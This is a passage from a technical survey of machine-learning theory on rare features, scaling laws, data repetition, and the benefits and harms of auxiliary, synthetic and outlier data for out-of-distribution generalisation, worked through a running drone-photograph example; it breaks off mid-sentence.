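Zhao and Ren assume that the model learns a feature the first time it appears, and note that noisy data require a richer model. Memorisation is one reason this assumption can fail. If a feature needs $T$ examples, the boundary moves to the rank where $n\rho_r = T$, so $n/T$ replaces $n$ in the error formula. The exponent stays the same, but reaching a given error takes about $T$ times as much data.

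With $\zeta = 2$ and 10,000 examples, the 78 most common features each have an expected count of at least 1, but only the top nine have an expected count of at least 64. If $T = 64$, the errors in the first row of the table rise to about 3.2% in distribution and 28.5% out of distribution.

A threshold that increases with rarity does change the exponent. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, derive the effect for in-distribution error. If the $r$-th feature needs about $r^{\delta}$ examples, where $\delta$ is now a growth rate, their argument gives

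$$\text{error} \propto n^{-(\beta-1)/(\zeta+\delta)}$$

for a general $\beta$. The patch model suggests one way this could happen. A cubic network needs $(\sigma/\|v_r\|)^3$ examples, so if rarer features are also fainter, with lengths falling as $r^{-1/3}$, the threshold grows in proportion to $r$ and $\delta = 1$. With $\zeta = 2$, halving the error would then take 8 times the data in distribution and about 33,000 times on the OOD test set with $\beta = 1.2$.

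### Skills as discrete units

The same reasoning underlies a theory of why the average error of language models falls smoothly as data and model size grow. The theory treats a model's knowledge as a collection of discrete skills, called quanta, each of which the model either has or lacks. The model learns the most frequently used skills first.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, set out the argument. Suppose that the $k$-th skill is needed with a probability proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that lacking any skill costs the same amount whenever it is needed. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the strength of a misleading trace.) A model with the first $m$ skills then has an excess error proportional to $m^{-\alpha}$. If each skill takes up a fixed number of parameters, $m$ grows in proportion to model size, and the excess error falls as the number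 of parameters to the power $-\alpha$. If each skill needs a fixed number of examples, the error falls as

$$n^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}.$$

This is Zhao and Ren's exponent with $\beta = \zeta = 1 + \alpha$. Adding data helps less than adding parameters here because each new skill is rarer than the last, so more data is needed to get enough examples of it.

Minniti and colleagues tested whether average error can fall smoothly when a network learns each skill abruptly. They trained a network on 64 tasks, each of which asked whether two particular bits of an input were equal or different. The frequency of the $r$-th task was proportional to $1/r$. The error on each task dropped sharply, but at different times, and the drop in average error was about 23 times as broad as the drop on a typical task. The network tended to learn more frequent tasks first, with a rank correlation of $-0.80$ between frequency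 and learning time. There were exceptions to this order, so frequency was not the only influence.

They then built larger sets of related tasks with a controlled $\alpha$. When they varied the size of the network, the measured exponents were close to the predicted ones:

| $\alpha$ | Parameter exponent, predicted | Measured | Data exponent, predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
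| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

The results for data are weaker evidence. In the last row, the measured exponent was 0.43 in the first half of the fitted range and 0.12 in the second, so 0.29 is an average over a curve that keeps flattening. The data also came from a continuous stream of new examples, so the network trained for longer as it saw more, and the experiment can't separate the effect of more data from the effect of longer training.

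Parity tasks suit the theory because a network can learn each one in a single step. Minniti and colleagues say it is unclear whether networks also learn more complex skills all at once. In the patch model, this depends on the activation, since only the cubic network has a sharp threshold.

### What a narrow network leaves out

So far, the network has had room for every feature but failed to learn some because it had too few examples. A small network can neglect rare features even with unlimited data. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) study this in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, using a model without noise patches.

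Their data mix 32 regression tasks, in which the network predicts numbers instead of a class. Task $k$ appears with frequency $\rho_k$ and depends on its own set of features, at right angles to those of all other tasks. The strength $\lambda_{k,j}$ of a task's $j$-th feature is how much squared error the network avoids on that task by using the feature, and it is proportional to $j^{-2}$. All tasks share one layer that can keep only $N$ directions of the input, and each task has its own output layer. The network is wide enough for any one task alone, but together the tasks must compete for space in the shared layer.

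Huang and colleagues prove that the best shared layer keeps the $N$ features with the largest value of

$$u_{k,j} = \rho_k\,\lambda_{k,j},$$

or frequency times strength. The total error is the sum of this quantity over all the features left out, so keeping the largest values minimises it.

In a version with two tasks, suppose one makes up 99.9% of the data and the other 0.1%, with strengths $1/j^2$ in both. The rare task's strongest feature has a value of 0.001. The common task's 31st feature has a value of $0.999/31^2 = 0.00104$, and its 32nd has 0.00098. A network of width 31 therefore represents only features of the common task, including some very weak ones. Its error on the training mix is 2% of what it would be with no features, but on a test mix with 90% of the rare task, the figure is 90%. At width 32, the network adds the strongest rare feature, which removes 61% of the error on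 the rare task. If the rare task made up 0.01% of the data, the network would need a width of 100 to add that feature.

Huang and colleagues trained networks of different widths for 100,000 steps and plotted which tasks each network retained against task frequency. Wider networks retained rarer tasks, consistent with the theorem. Training up to ten times longer did not reduce the error further.

The theorem describes the best possible network, and Huang and colleagues also explain how training reaches it. Each rare example moves even a narrow network slightly towards learning its feature. But the common tasks still have more valuable features left to learn, and their updates soon overwrite the change. In a wider network, the common tasks have little remaining error and so produce only weak updates, which lets the network learn the rare feature gradually, over repeated appearances.

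To test this, they withheld a rare task for a number of steps and then showed all the missed examples in one batch, so that its overall frequency didn't change. With gaps of 1,280 steps, narrow networks learned some of the task each time it appeared and forgot it before the next time. Wide networks retained more of it and improved over time. Longer gaps hurt networks of every width, but narrow ones much more. Huang and colleagues found a similar advantage for larger models when they inserted artificial tasks into the training text of language models.

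This mechanism is almost the reverse of gradient starvation, in which common and rare features occur in the same inputs. Here, the tasks have separate inputs, so fitting the common tasks weakens only their own gradient, and the rare task benefits.

Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, obtain a related result for predicting the next word of a text from the current word alone. Each word has a fixed random vector of $N$ numbers, and the model learns only how to turn these vectors into predictions. A word with frequency $p_i$ keeps a fraction of about $\nu/(p_i + \nu)$ of its initial error, where the cutoff $\nu$ follows from the width through

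$$N = \sum_i \frac{p_i}{p_i + \nu}.$$

The model predicts well after words much more common than the cutoff $\nu$ and poorly after much rarer ones. Increasing the width $N$ lowers the cutoff, but training on more text does not remove this error. If word frequency falls with rank $r$ as $r^{-\zeta}$, with $\zeta$ above 1, the error from limited width falls as $N^{-(\zeta-1)}$, the same exponent as in the theory of discrete skills.

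Word frequencies in real text fall more slowly. Enoch and Dohmatob measured exponents of 0.935 and 0.944 in two collections of English text, WikiText-2 and OpenWebText, so the power law for $\zeta > 1$ doesn't apply and the size of the vocabulary matters. In the large-vocabulary limit with an exponent of exactly 1, a width equal to the square root of the vocabulary size still leaves about half of the error. In experiments on both collections, the error followed the predicted curves closely.

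Common features can also take up capacity in sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to break a network's internal activity down into separate features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) considers features that vary continuously, like the angle of an object. An autoencoder can keep lowering its error by representing a common feature of this kind in ever finer detail, and this can lower the error more than representing a rare feature would. The autoencoder might therefore miss a rare feature even if the network has learned it.

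Extra width does not solve the problem in the running example, where the network has room for the view from above but only ten photographs of it. Extra width may even encourage memorisation. Xu and colleagues analyse a model in which each training text has a part unique to it and a part whose patterns recur in new texts. As the capacity to memorise the unique parts grows and the data stay fixed, the weight that plain training gives to the recurring part shrinks to zero. They measure the harm as a higher loss on new texts, but a small weight can still be enough for correct classification, as it was with the single photograph earlier.

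### Repeated passes over the same data

Developers who run out of new data often train on the same data several times. Each repetition of the ten photographs above presents the same ten noise vectors, so the feature gains no advantage over the noise of any one photograph. In the growth equations, extra passes only add training time. The minor-feature count stays at 10 after 100 passes, even though the network has processed photographs with that feature 1,000 times.

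Xu and colleagues make the same assumption about language models. In their version of the theory, a skill is within reach only if enough of the distinct text uses it, and repetition creates no new rare skills. The number of skills a model can learn is then at most the smaller of two limits:

$$m \lesssim \min\left\{a N,\; b\,U^{1/(1+\alpha)}\right\}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $U$ is the amount of distinct text measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Increasing the model size helps only when it sets the lower of the two limits, and the same is true of the amount of text.

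Repetition can still help a model learn from the examples it has, but how much it helps depends on the data. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared repeated text with the same total amount of distinct text. For mathematical text, repetition was largely an adequate substitute. For Wikipedia text, two passes raised the error only a little, but heavier repetition was much worse. The reason may be that mathematical texts reuse a modest number of methods, while Wikipedia contains many facts that each appear only a few times. However, the comparison did not measure how often individual facts or methods occurred, so other differences between the two kinds of text could also explain the result.

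Xu and colleagues tested the two limits on 20 combinations of model size and amount of distinct text, with models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters and 100 to 400 million tokens of text. They tuned the number of passes and other training settings for each combination, so the smaller text collections were repeated as often as was useful. More distinct text still lowered the loss, and lowered it more for larger models.

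The standard formula for language-model loss adds one term for model size and another for data, which implies that extra text helps models of every size equally. Xu and colleagues replaced it with a smooth version of the two limits. They fitted their formula to the three smaller text collections, and it predicted the losses on the largest with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the standard formula.

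The better fit supports the idea that data and model size jointly limit what a model learns, but it provides little evidence about rare skills in particular, because the experiment measured only average loss. It also doesn't show how quickly skill frequencies fall, because the fitted $\alpha$ was 0.14 on these models and 0.59 on models from another research group. Under the theory, halving the excess loss of a very large model would take about 260 times as much distinct text if $\alpha$ is 0.14 and about 6 times as much if it is 0.59.

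## When does auxiliary out-of-distribution data help, and when does it hurt?

Collecting more data from the usual source yields few examples of a rare feature. Developers can instead add auxiliary data, which are training examples from another distribution, from a source where the feature is common. For example, a drone company's archive might supply images of cars and boats seen from above.

### Sixty inputs or 54,000

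Suppose the auxiliary data have the same mix as the OOD test set in the running example, so that 90% of the inputs carry the minor feature. The cubic network needs about 64 examples of this feature and has ten. The missing 54 could come from either source:

$$\frac{54}{0.9} = 60 \text{ auxiliary inputs} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{54}{0.001} = 54{,}000 \text{ in-distribution inputs}.$$

The near-linear network needs only six more examples of the minor feature, which would take about seven auxiliary inputs or 6,000 in-distribution ones. The ratio is always 900, apart from rounding, because the minor feature is 900 times as common in the auxiliary data. Auxiliary data are therefore cheaper unless a drone photograph costs more than 900 times as much to collect and label as an ordinary one.

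Since 64 is only just enough, a cautious developer would add more than 60. With 100 auxiliary inputs, the minor-feature count rises to 100. By the growth equations, the network then learns the minor feature in about 20,000 units of time, less than the 30,300 it would need to memorise a photograph. The OOD error falls from 45% to almost zero. The time to learn the major feature barely changes, from 198 to 200, so in-distribution accuracy does not fall.

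Adding the auxiliary inputs after the network has memorised the original ten photographs works about as well. By then, those photographs barely change the weights, but they have already raised the alignment with the minor feature from 0.0100 to 0.0122, which makes up for their lost influence.

With more minor features, the auxiliary set has to be larger. If $K$ features split a share $\mu$ of the main set and a share $\mu'$ of the auxiliary set equally, and each needs $T$ examples, the number of auxiliary inputs is

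$$m = \frac{KT - n\mu}{\mu'} .$$

For ten viewpoints that split the same ten photographs, this gives $(640 - 10)/0.9 = 700$. That is enough only if the developer fixes the number of photographs per viewpoint. If the viewpoints occur at random, some will fall short of 64, and the developer needs about 940 photographs for a 95% chance that all ten reach it.

If an auxiliary set shows only one of the ten viewpoints, the model doesn't learn the other nine, however large the set is. Those nine account for 81% of the OOD test inputs, so the error falls only from 45% to 40.5%.

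### What has been proved

No published theorem proves both that plain training fails on inputs that depend on minor features and that adding auxiliary OOD data repairs the failure. The closest results prove both a failure and its repair, but for a different remedy or a different kind of training.

Shen and colleagues prove two theorems whose data model is closest to this setting, but their remedy is to train on transformed copies of the training examples rather than on new data.

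Oh and Yun's theorem for plain training implies a result about adding auxiliary data, although they do not state it in this form. If the main and auxiliary sets both come from the feature-noise model, with the same features and noise, then so does their union, with different feature frequencies. The theorem can therefore be applied to each of the main set and the union. Trained on the main set, the network performs at chance on a rare feature when $n\rho \ll \alpha^2D^2$, where $D$ is the length of the dominant noise and $\alpha$ is the strength of the misleading trace. Trained on the union, it learns every feature whose share stays constant as the problem grows, provided that $D^2/\beta \ll n + m$, where $\beta$ is the slope of the activation for negative inputs. To keep a rare feature's share constant, the auxiliary set has to grow in proportion to the main set. The growth equations require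 much less auxiliary data, since 60 auxiliary inputs are only 0.6% of the training data.

Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Feature Learning in Parameter Transfer*, prove that data from a second source can help or hurt, but in their setting training uses the two sources one after the other. Each auxiliary input has the signal $y(u + v_1)$ in one patch and noise in the other. Target inputs have the signal $y(u + v_2)$ instead, so the two signals share only the vector $u$. A first ReLU network trains on $N_1$ auxiliary examples. A second network copies a share $a$ of its neurons from the first, starts the rest at random, and trains on $N_2$ target examples.

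Let $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ be the standard deviations of one noise coordinate in the two sources, and $d$ the number of coordinates in a patch. Without the copied neurons, the second network fits its training data but has a test error of at least 10% if

$$N_2\,\|u+v_2\|^4 \le C\,\sigma_2^4\, d .$$

With them, the error is close to the lowest possible if

$$\frac{a^2 N_1\,\|u\|^4}{\sigma_1^2\,\sigma_2^2\, d} \ge C' .$$

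The paper does not specify the constants $C$ and $C'$. The dimension $d$ must be at least on the order of the square of the larger sample size, up to logarithmic factors. Copying half of the neurons instead of all quadruples the number of auxiliary examples needed.

If $u$ is the whole signal, has length 1 and comes with equally strong noise in both sources, both conditions compare a sample size with $\sigma^4/d$, where $\sigma$ is again the length of the noise vector. In that case, once the network copies all the neurons, an auxiliary example helps about as much as a target example. In the running example, where the noise is four times as long as the feature, $\sigma^4/d$ is only 0.00026. The noise would have to be roughly 56 times as long as the feature for ten photographs to be too few under this theorem. The theorem also doesn't cover a mix of common and rare features, because every target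 input has the same signal.

In their experiments on real images, Yuan and colleagues trained the first network on some classes of CIFAR-10 and the second on two others. Without copied weights, a standard network reached 90.80% accuracy on the two classes. With them, accuracy rose to 94.20% when the auxiliary set was twice as large as the target set and 97.20% when it was four times as large. Since the classes differed, the benefit presumably came from general visual features. The experiment did not test whether the network had learned any particular rare feature.

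More detailed labels for the same training inputs can also help when test inputs lack the common feature. In the patch model of *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (2023), an easy input has one feature shared by its whole class and another specific to its subclass. A hard input has noise in place of the class feature, so only the subclass feature can be used to classify it. The network trains only on easy inputs. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) proves that training on class labels gives a small error on easy inputs but a large one on hard inputs, while training on subclass labels makes both errors small. Because the class feature is the same across subclasses, a network trained on subclass labels has to learn the subclass features too.

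### Conditions for the repair

The calculation of 60 inputs assumed that the auxiliary photographs show the same feature as the test inputs, are labeled by the same rule, and contain noise new to the network. The next table shows what happens to the minimum-norm linear classifier from earlier when one of these assumptions fails. With 54 auxiliary photographs added to the ten original ones, the table gives the classifier's score for a new photograph from above, where 1 is ideal. This score is also roughly the strongest trace of the wrong class's major feature that the classifier can withstand.

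| Auxiliary photographs | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.38 |
| Same feature, correct labels, fresh noise | 0.80 |
| The same, with noise half as long | 0.93 |
| Related feature, inner product 0.5 with the minor feature | 0.59 |
| Unrelated feature, inner product 0 | 0.38 |
| Opposed feature, inner product −0.5 | 0.08 |
| One label in five wrong | 0.53 |
| All labels reversed | −0.55 |
| Exact copies of the original ten | 0.38 |

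Auxiliary images of a related feature can partly substitute for images of the minor feature. Satellite images, for instance, show the roofs of cars from directly overhead and with less detail than a drone's camera. In the cubic network, even a small overlap between the two features can be enough to learn the minor feature if the auxiliary set is large. With 200 auxiliary photographs of a feature whose inner product with the minor feature is 0.1, the network learns the related feature by time 10,100. The network's alignment with the minor feature is then about 0.1, ten times the starting value. It needs another 18,400 units of time to learn the minor feature from the original ten photographs, and it finishes slightly before it would have memorised them.

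A mislabelled photograph pushes the weights away from the feature as strongly as a correctly labelled one pushes them towards it, so wrong labels cancel right ones. With one label in five wrong, the cubic network needs 100 auxiliary inputs instead of 60. If half the labels are wrong, no number is enough. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the standard distinction between covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the labelling rule stays the same, and concept shift, where the rule itself changes. The running example is covariate shift. A drone company that labels amphibious vehicles "boat" when they are labelled "car" in the main set would introduce some concept shift.

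Adding exact copies of the ten photographs helps no more than training on the originals repeatedly. Generated variants with new noise can strengthen a slowly learned feature, but *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* (2025) proves that repeating the same examples amplifies their noise instead.

Auxiliary data help more when they are less noisy. If the noise in the auxiliary photographs has length 2 instead of 4, the cubic network takes much longer to memorise them, and about eight are enough. In the theorem by Yuan and colleagues, a smaller $\sigma_1$ also lowers the number of auxiliary examples needed. But the auxiliary source must not introduce a new shortcut. If the drone company photographed every car on asphalt and every boat on water, the network could fit all of the company's pictures using the background, without learning roofs and decks.

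Adding data also does little for features that the new data do not cover. In *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023) found that a larger mixed training set does not always lower the error on OOD data. They define OOD inputs as those outside the convex hull of the training mixture (the set of all weighted averages of training inputs), where their error bound is looser. In the patch model, an input with an unseen feature at right angles to all the others lies outside the hull, no matter how many training examples contain the other features.

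Generated images often have the same limitation. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) tested several generation methods on medical triage images and on a larger set of robotic welding images. The generated images did not consistently improve on AugMix, a method that only transforms existing images. The realistic, correctly labelled ones tended to be easier to classify than real images, which suggests that they were mostly similar to what the classifier could already handle.

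### Overlap between the training and test distributions

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, express coverage as a single number. Let $P(E)$ be the probability of a set of inputs $E$ in training and $P'(E)$ its probability in the test distribution. The overlap at error level $\epsilon$ is the smallest ratio between them for any set that makes up at least a share $\epsilon$ of the test distribution:

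$$r(\epsilon) = \inf_{E:\,P'(E)\ge\epsilon} \frac{P(E)}{P'(E)} .$$

Suppose a learned rule is wrong on at least a share $\epsilon$ of test inputs. Those inputs form one of the sets in the definition, so they have a probability of at least $\epsilon r$ in training. A training set that is large enough to contradict every rule with a training-distribution error of $\epsilon r$ will therefore also rule out every rule with a test error of $\epsilon$. A classical result gives the required size:

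$$n \ge \frac{C\,V}{\epsilon r}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\,\epsilon r} .$$

Here $C$ is a constant, $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure, and $V$ is the VC-dimension of the class of rules under consideration. The VC-dimension measures how flexible the class is, and it equals the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Ignoring the logarithm, the number of examples grows as $1/r$.

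In the running example, photographs from above make up 0.1% of the training distribution and 90% of the test distribution, so the overlap $r$ is 1/900 for every $\epsilon$ up to 90%. Its inverse, 900, is the same ratio that separated the two ways of collecting data. For a test error of 5%, the factor $1/(\epsilon r)$ is 18,000. Adding the 60 auxiliary inputs raises the share of photographs from above to 0.64% and $r$ to about 1/141, which lowers the factor to about 2,800.

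If one of ten viewpoints is missing from the training distribution but makes up 9% of the test distribution, the theorem gives $r = 0$ for any $\epsilon$ up to 9%. No amount of data can then guarantee a test error below 9%.

In real photographs, something is almost always absent from training, such as a new camera or a new colour of paint, so $r$ would be zero even where nobody expects a failure. Aaronson and colleagues deal with this by considering sparse rules, which depend on at most $k$ of $p$ features. For sparse rules, the two distributions need to match only on the features that matter, and can differ in any way on the rest. If they match exactly on those, the number of examples needed is of order

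$$\frac{V_k + k\log p}{\epsilon}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $V_k$ bounds the VC-dimension of the rules on any fixed choice of $k$ features. The term $k\log p$ is the cost of finding out which features matter. A version for approximate matches also exists.

The features that matter include those the learned rule uses as well as those the correct rule uses. If the top-left pixel is red in every training image, a rule that gives the correct answer except when that pixel is yellow fits the training data perfectly. It fails on images where the pixel is yellow, even though the correct rule ignores that pixel.

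Sparsity allows the auxiliary photographs to differ from the test inputs in weather, camera or background, as long as the learned rule does not use these. It does not help with minor features, because the correct rule needs them. In the running example, the correct rule uses both views of a car, and the overlap on those two features is still 1/900.

The guarantee holds for every sparse rule that fits the training data, but gradient descent may learn a rule that isn't sparse. The cubic network's rule in the running example isn't sparse, because its weights contain the noise of ten photographs, spread over a million coordinates. This rule also fits the training set, but the theorem doesn't cover it. The class would have to be much larger to include such rules. Linear classifiers on a million numbers have a VC-dimension of about a million, so the bound would require at least 18 billion examples,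 before constants and logarithms.

Aaronson and colleagues also prove a version for rules that depend on a few directions in the input space instead of a few coordinates. A linear classifier that memorises noise is such a rule, since it uses only one direction, that of its weights. But the version's explicit bounds grow in proportion to the number of coordinates, so they still require far more than 10,000 examples. A guarantee for gradient descent needs something like the growth equations, which predict the solution that training reaches.

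### When more auxiliary data raises the error

In the patch model, unlike in other settings, one set of weights, $v_0 + v_1$, is right for both the main and the auxiliary data, so the auxiliary data can't pull the network away from the correct solution. In the running example, even a million auxiliary inputs would do no harm.

*The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* (De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) studies the case in which the two sources call for slightly different rules. It calls the test distribution the target and any other data OOD. Each input is one number. Target inputs of the two classes are centred at $-\mu$ and $\mu$, and OOD inputs at $\Delta-\mu$ and $\Delta+\mu$. The best threshold between the classes is therefore 0 for the target and $\Delta$ for the OOD data, so the best rule for each source would label an input between the two thresholds differently.

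The classifier, Fisher's linear discriminant, averages the inputs of each class and puts the dividing line halfway between the averages. With $n$ target inputs, $m$ OOD inputs and a standard deviation $s$ within each class, the position of the line has a mean squared error of

$$\left(\frac{m\Delta}{n+m}\right)^2 + \frac{s^2}{n+m} .$$

The first term is the squared bias, which grows as the OOD inputs pull the line towards $\Delta$. The second is the variance, which shrinks as the sample grows. Let $h = m\Delta/(n+m)$ be the bias. For $s = 1$, the share of target inputs that end up on the wrong side of the line is

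$$\tfrac12\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{h-\mu}{t}\right)+\tfrac12\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{h+\mu}{t}\right), \qquad t=\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n+m}},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

The error is lowest approximately where the squared error of the line is, which is at

$$\frac{m}{n+m} = \frac{s^2}{2n\Delta^2} .$$

Beyond this point, additional OOD inputs raise the error, and at twice this share the error is the same as without any OOD data. If the right-hand side is 1 or more, the shift is so small relative to the noise that more OOD data always helps.

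De Silva and colleagues plot a case with $n = 100$ and $\Delta = 1.6$ in which the error is lowest at $m = 28$. The data in that plot must be much noisier than the printed formula assumes, because the best number of OOD inputs would be less than one with $s = 1$ and reaches 28 only when $s$ is about 10.6. At that noise level, adding 28 OOD inputs reduces the squared error of the line by about 11%, but adding more than about 78 makes the error larger than adding none.

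The same pattern appeared in neural networks. In one experiment, networks learned to tell birds from cats in CIFAR-10, with rotated birds and cats as the OOD images. Adding more OOD images always lowered the error when the rotation was small, but when it was large, the error fell at first and then rose. At 60 and 135 degrees, a training set with 20 times as many rotated as upright images gave a higher error than one with fewer rotated images. Results were similar for blurred images of frogs and horses, and for sketches added to a set of only ten photographs per class.

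The error did not always turn upward. When the target was CIFAR-10 and the OOD data were ImageNet pictures of the same classes, more OOD images steadily lowered the error, though less than the same number of CIFAR-10 images would have. The upturn also shrank or disappeared when the target sample was larger. This may be because, in the formula above, the best share of OOD inputs shrinks as $n$ grows, so the first ones added reduce the error less.

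Standard image augmentation, tuning the training settings and pretraining on other data did not stop the error from rising as the number of OOD images grew. Giving the OOD images a suitable weight in the loss did stop it, but this requires knowing which images are OOD. A developer who deliberately added an auxiliary set knows this, but one who gathered images from many places may not.

In the running example, the target corresponds to the OOD test set in these experiments, and the 10,000 original photographs correspond to the foreign data. The side views could do harm only if learning them conflicted with learning the view from above, which could happen if their features overlapped negatively or the network were too narrow to represent both.

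Yuan and colleagues prove that harm can also occur in a feature-noise model. Copying neurons from the first network makes the second one worse when

$$\frac{\|u+v_2\|^2}{\|u\|^2} \;\ge\; \frac{a N_1\sigma_2^2}{N_2\sigma_1^2} \;\ge\; C ,$$

so when the shared feature is weak and the auxiliary set is large. With equal noise, all neurons copied and ten times as many auxiliary as target examples, the shared part must account for at most a tenth of the signal's squared length. (This assumes that 10 exceeds the unspecified constant.) The first network then has large weights that respond to little of the target's signal but amplify its noise. In a simulation with no shared feature at all, copying neurons lowered accuracy below that of a network trained from scratch.

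Auxiliary data may also do harm when the labelling rules don't conflict. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How does promoting the minority fraction affect generalization?*, assume that one rule labels all groups of inputs, and that each group has its own mean and spread. They bound the error on each group and study how the bounds change as one group's share of a fixed-size training set grows. If all the group means have the same length, the bounds improve when the growing group has the smallest spread and get worse, even for the growing group itself, when it has the largest. The theorem covers only upper limits on the error, but Li and colleagues also observed effects in both directions on real images. This effect would not arise in the running example, because both views have the same noise.

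### The best amount of synthetic data

A developer who cannot find real photographs from above might generate some. Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Real Data*, derive how many synthetic examples to add to $N$ real ones when the generator is imperfect. They study kernel regression, a method that predicts a number from an input's similarity to the training inputs, and replace the synthetic sample with a penalty that pulls the learned function towards the generator's own function. A stronger penalty makes the result less sensitive to chance in the real data but passes on more of the generator's mistakes, so the bound on the error is U-shaped. The best number of synthetic examples is of order

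$$M^* \asymp \left(1+\frac{\sigma_y^2}{\mathcal D}\right)^{\frac{4b}{16b+1}} N^{\frac{12b+1}{16b+1}} ,$$

where $\sigma_y^2$ is the variance of the label noise, $\mathcal D$ measures how far the generator's function is from the true one, and $b$ measures how quickly the kernel's eigenvalues fall.

When $b$ is large, the exponents approach 1/4 and 3/4. If the label noise is 15 times $\mathcal D$ and all constants are 1, the best number of synthetic examples is then about 2,000 for 10,000 real examples and 63,000 for a million. The best ratio of synthetic to real data falls from 20% to 6% because imperfect synthetic data is less useful when there is more real data. With a perfect generator, $\mathcal D = 0$ and there is no upper limit on the number of synthetic examples.

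Shidani and colleagues found the predicted U-shape in experiments on CIFAR-10 and on brain scans of patients with multiple sclerosis. They also extended the theory to combining synthetic data from the test distribution with real data from another, as when a developer generates drone photographs. The formula shows how the best amount of synthetic data changes with the sample size and the quality of the generator. But the developer can't use it to calculate how many photographs to generate, because it leaves out constant factors and because $\mathcal D$ compares the generator with the true function, which the developer doesn't know.

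*High-dimensional Analysis of Synthetic Data Selection* (Rezaei, Kovacevic and colleagues, 2025) analyses linear regression on a mix of real and synthetic data that follow the same labelling rule. As long as the real set is not too small relative to the synthetic set, the test error depends on the covariance of the synthetic data, which describes how much they vary in each direction, and not on their mean. In some settings, the error is lowest when this covariance matches that of the test data. For training deep networks, selecting generated images by matching covariance did as well as or better than several other selection methods.

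In the running example, the variance along the minor feature is the share of inputs that carry it, which is 0.1% in the training set and 90% in the OOD test set. Matching the covariance of the test data would therefore mean adding mostly photographs taken from above. The theorem does not quite cover this case, because Rezaei and colleagues assume that the real training data come from the test distribution.

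### Outliers as auxiliary data

Much of the work on auxiliary OOD data aims instead to train a detector that recognises unfamiliar inputs. The usual method, outlier exposure, trains the network to give low-confidence predictions on unlabelled auxiliary inputs. The network is trained on the ordinary loss for labelled data plus a penalty whenever its prediction on an outlier differs from equal probabilities for all classes.

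Outliers used to train a detector can come from any sufficiently broad distribution, unlike a labelled auxiliary set for repairing a minor feature, which must contain the features that the test inputs will have. According to *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), the outliers do not need to resemble the unfamiliar inputs that the detector will receive. The paper's benchmark requires the two to come from different groups of datasets so that the test is fair. *AP-OOD* (2026) describes the outliers as a stand-in for unfamiliar inputs that developers cannot collect in advance, and notes that a large and diverse set is not always available.

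A network that has not learned a minor feature is also a poor detector of unfamiliar inputs. Lei and colleagues measure familiarity by a network's highest output. They prove that if a share $\mu$ of familiar inputs shows all the features of their class, a single network mistakes at most about $(1-\mu)/2$ of familiar inputs for unfamiliar ones. In the multi-view model, $\mu$ is 80%, so the bound is 10%, the share of inputs that show only the feature the network missed. The bound drops to nearly zero for a network that has learned every feature by imitating an ensemble. In the running example, the memorising classifier's score has a magnitude of about 1 for a side view and about 0.05 for a new photograph from above. A detector using these scores would therefore flag almost all photographs from above as unfamiliar. This might prevent wrong answers, but it would also reject 90% of the OOD test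 set.

Outlier exposure could make this worse if the outliers contain the minor feature. Suppose the outlier set includes 54 unlabelled photographs of cars and boats taken from above, and the minimum-norm classifier has to give each of them a score of 0. Its score for a new photograph taken from above then falls from 0.38 to 0.125. With correct labels, the same 54 photographs would have raised the score to 0.80. At 0.125, a trace of the wrong class with a strength of 0.2 is enough to cause an error.

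Lei and colleagues raise a similar objection about features they call minor, meaning faint rather than rare. They found that networks often respond to outliers as if the outliers contained weak versions of familiar features. Outlier exposure treats these faint features as pure noise and trains the network to ignore them. Their alternative lets the network respond to the features in proportion to their strength, and it detected outliers better in most of their comparisons.

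Some researchers suppress features on purpose. *Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) also trains a network to give all classes equal probabilities on auxiliary images, but does so to improve classification. In its theoretical model, the auxiliary images share the unwanted features of the main data but lack the useful ones, so the training should mainly weaken the unwanted ones. If the images contained a useful minor feature, the training would weaken that too.

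Auxiliary images that contain no features can still help, but only with rare classes. The OPeN method replaces some repeated images of rare classes with images of random pixels, labelled as members of those classes. Lee and Lee (2023), in *[Re] Pure Noise to the Rescue of Insufficient Data*, replicated the method on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. Compared with only repeating real images, OPeN raised accuracy on the two rarest classes by 8.2% and lowered it on the two most common by 0.9%. Overall accuracy rose from 83.22% to 85.04% when the network normalised noise images separately from real ones, but fell to 81.81% with standard normalisation.

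Lee and Lee also found that the network had become more likely to assign unfamiliar images to a rare class, so part of the gain may come from a change in how likely it is to assign images to each class. Such a change would not help with the view from above, because that view is equally rare among cars and boats. Adding images of random pixels would also leave the number of training images with the minor feature at ten.

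## What can be done with the data already in hand?

A developer who cannot obtain more photographs from above can still change how training uses the ten they have. Copying them, giving them more weight or switching to a faster optimiser can make the network learn the minor feature sooner. But the network must learn that feature before it memorises the photographs, so a change mainly helps if it speeds up learning the feature more than memorising the noise.

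### Repetition and reweighting

Suppose the training set contains each of the ten photographs $c$ times. It then has $N = 9{,}990 + 10c$ examples, and the middle factors in the growth equations become

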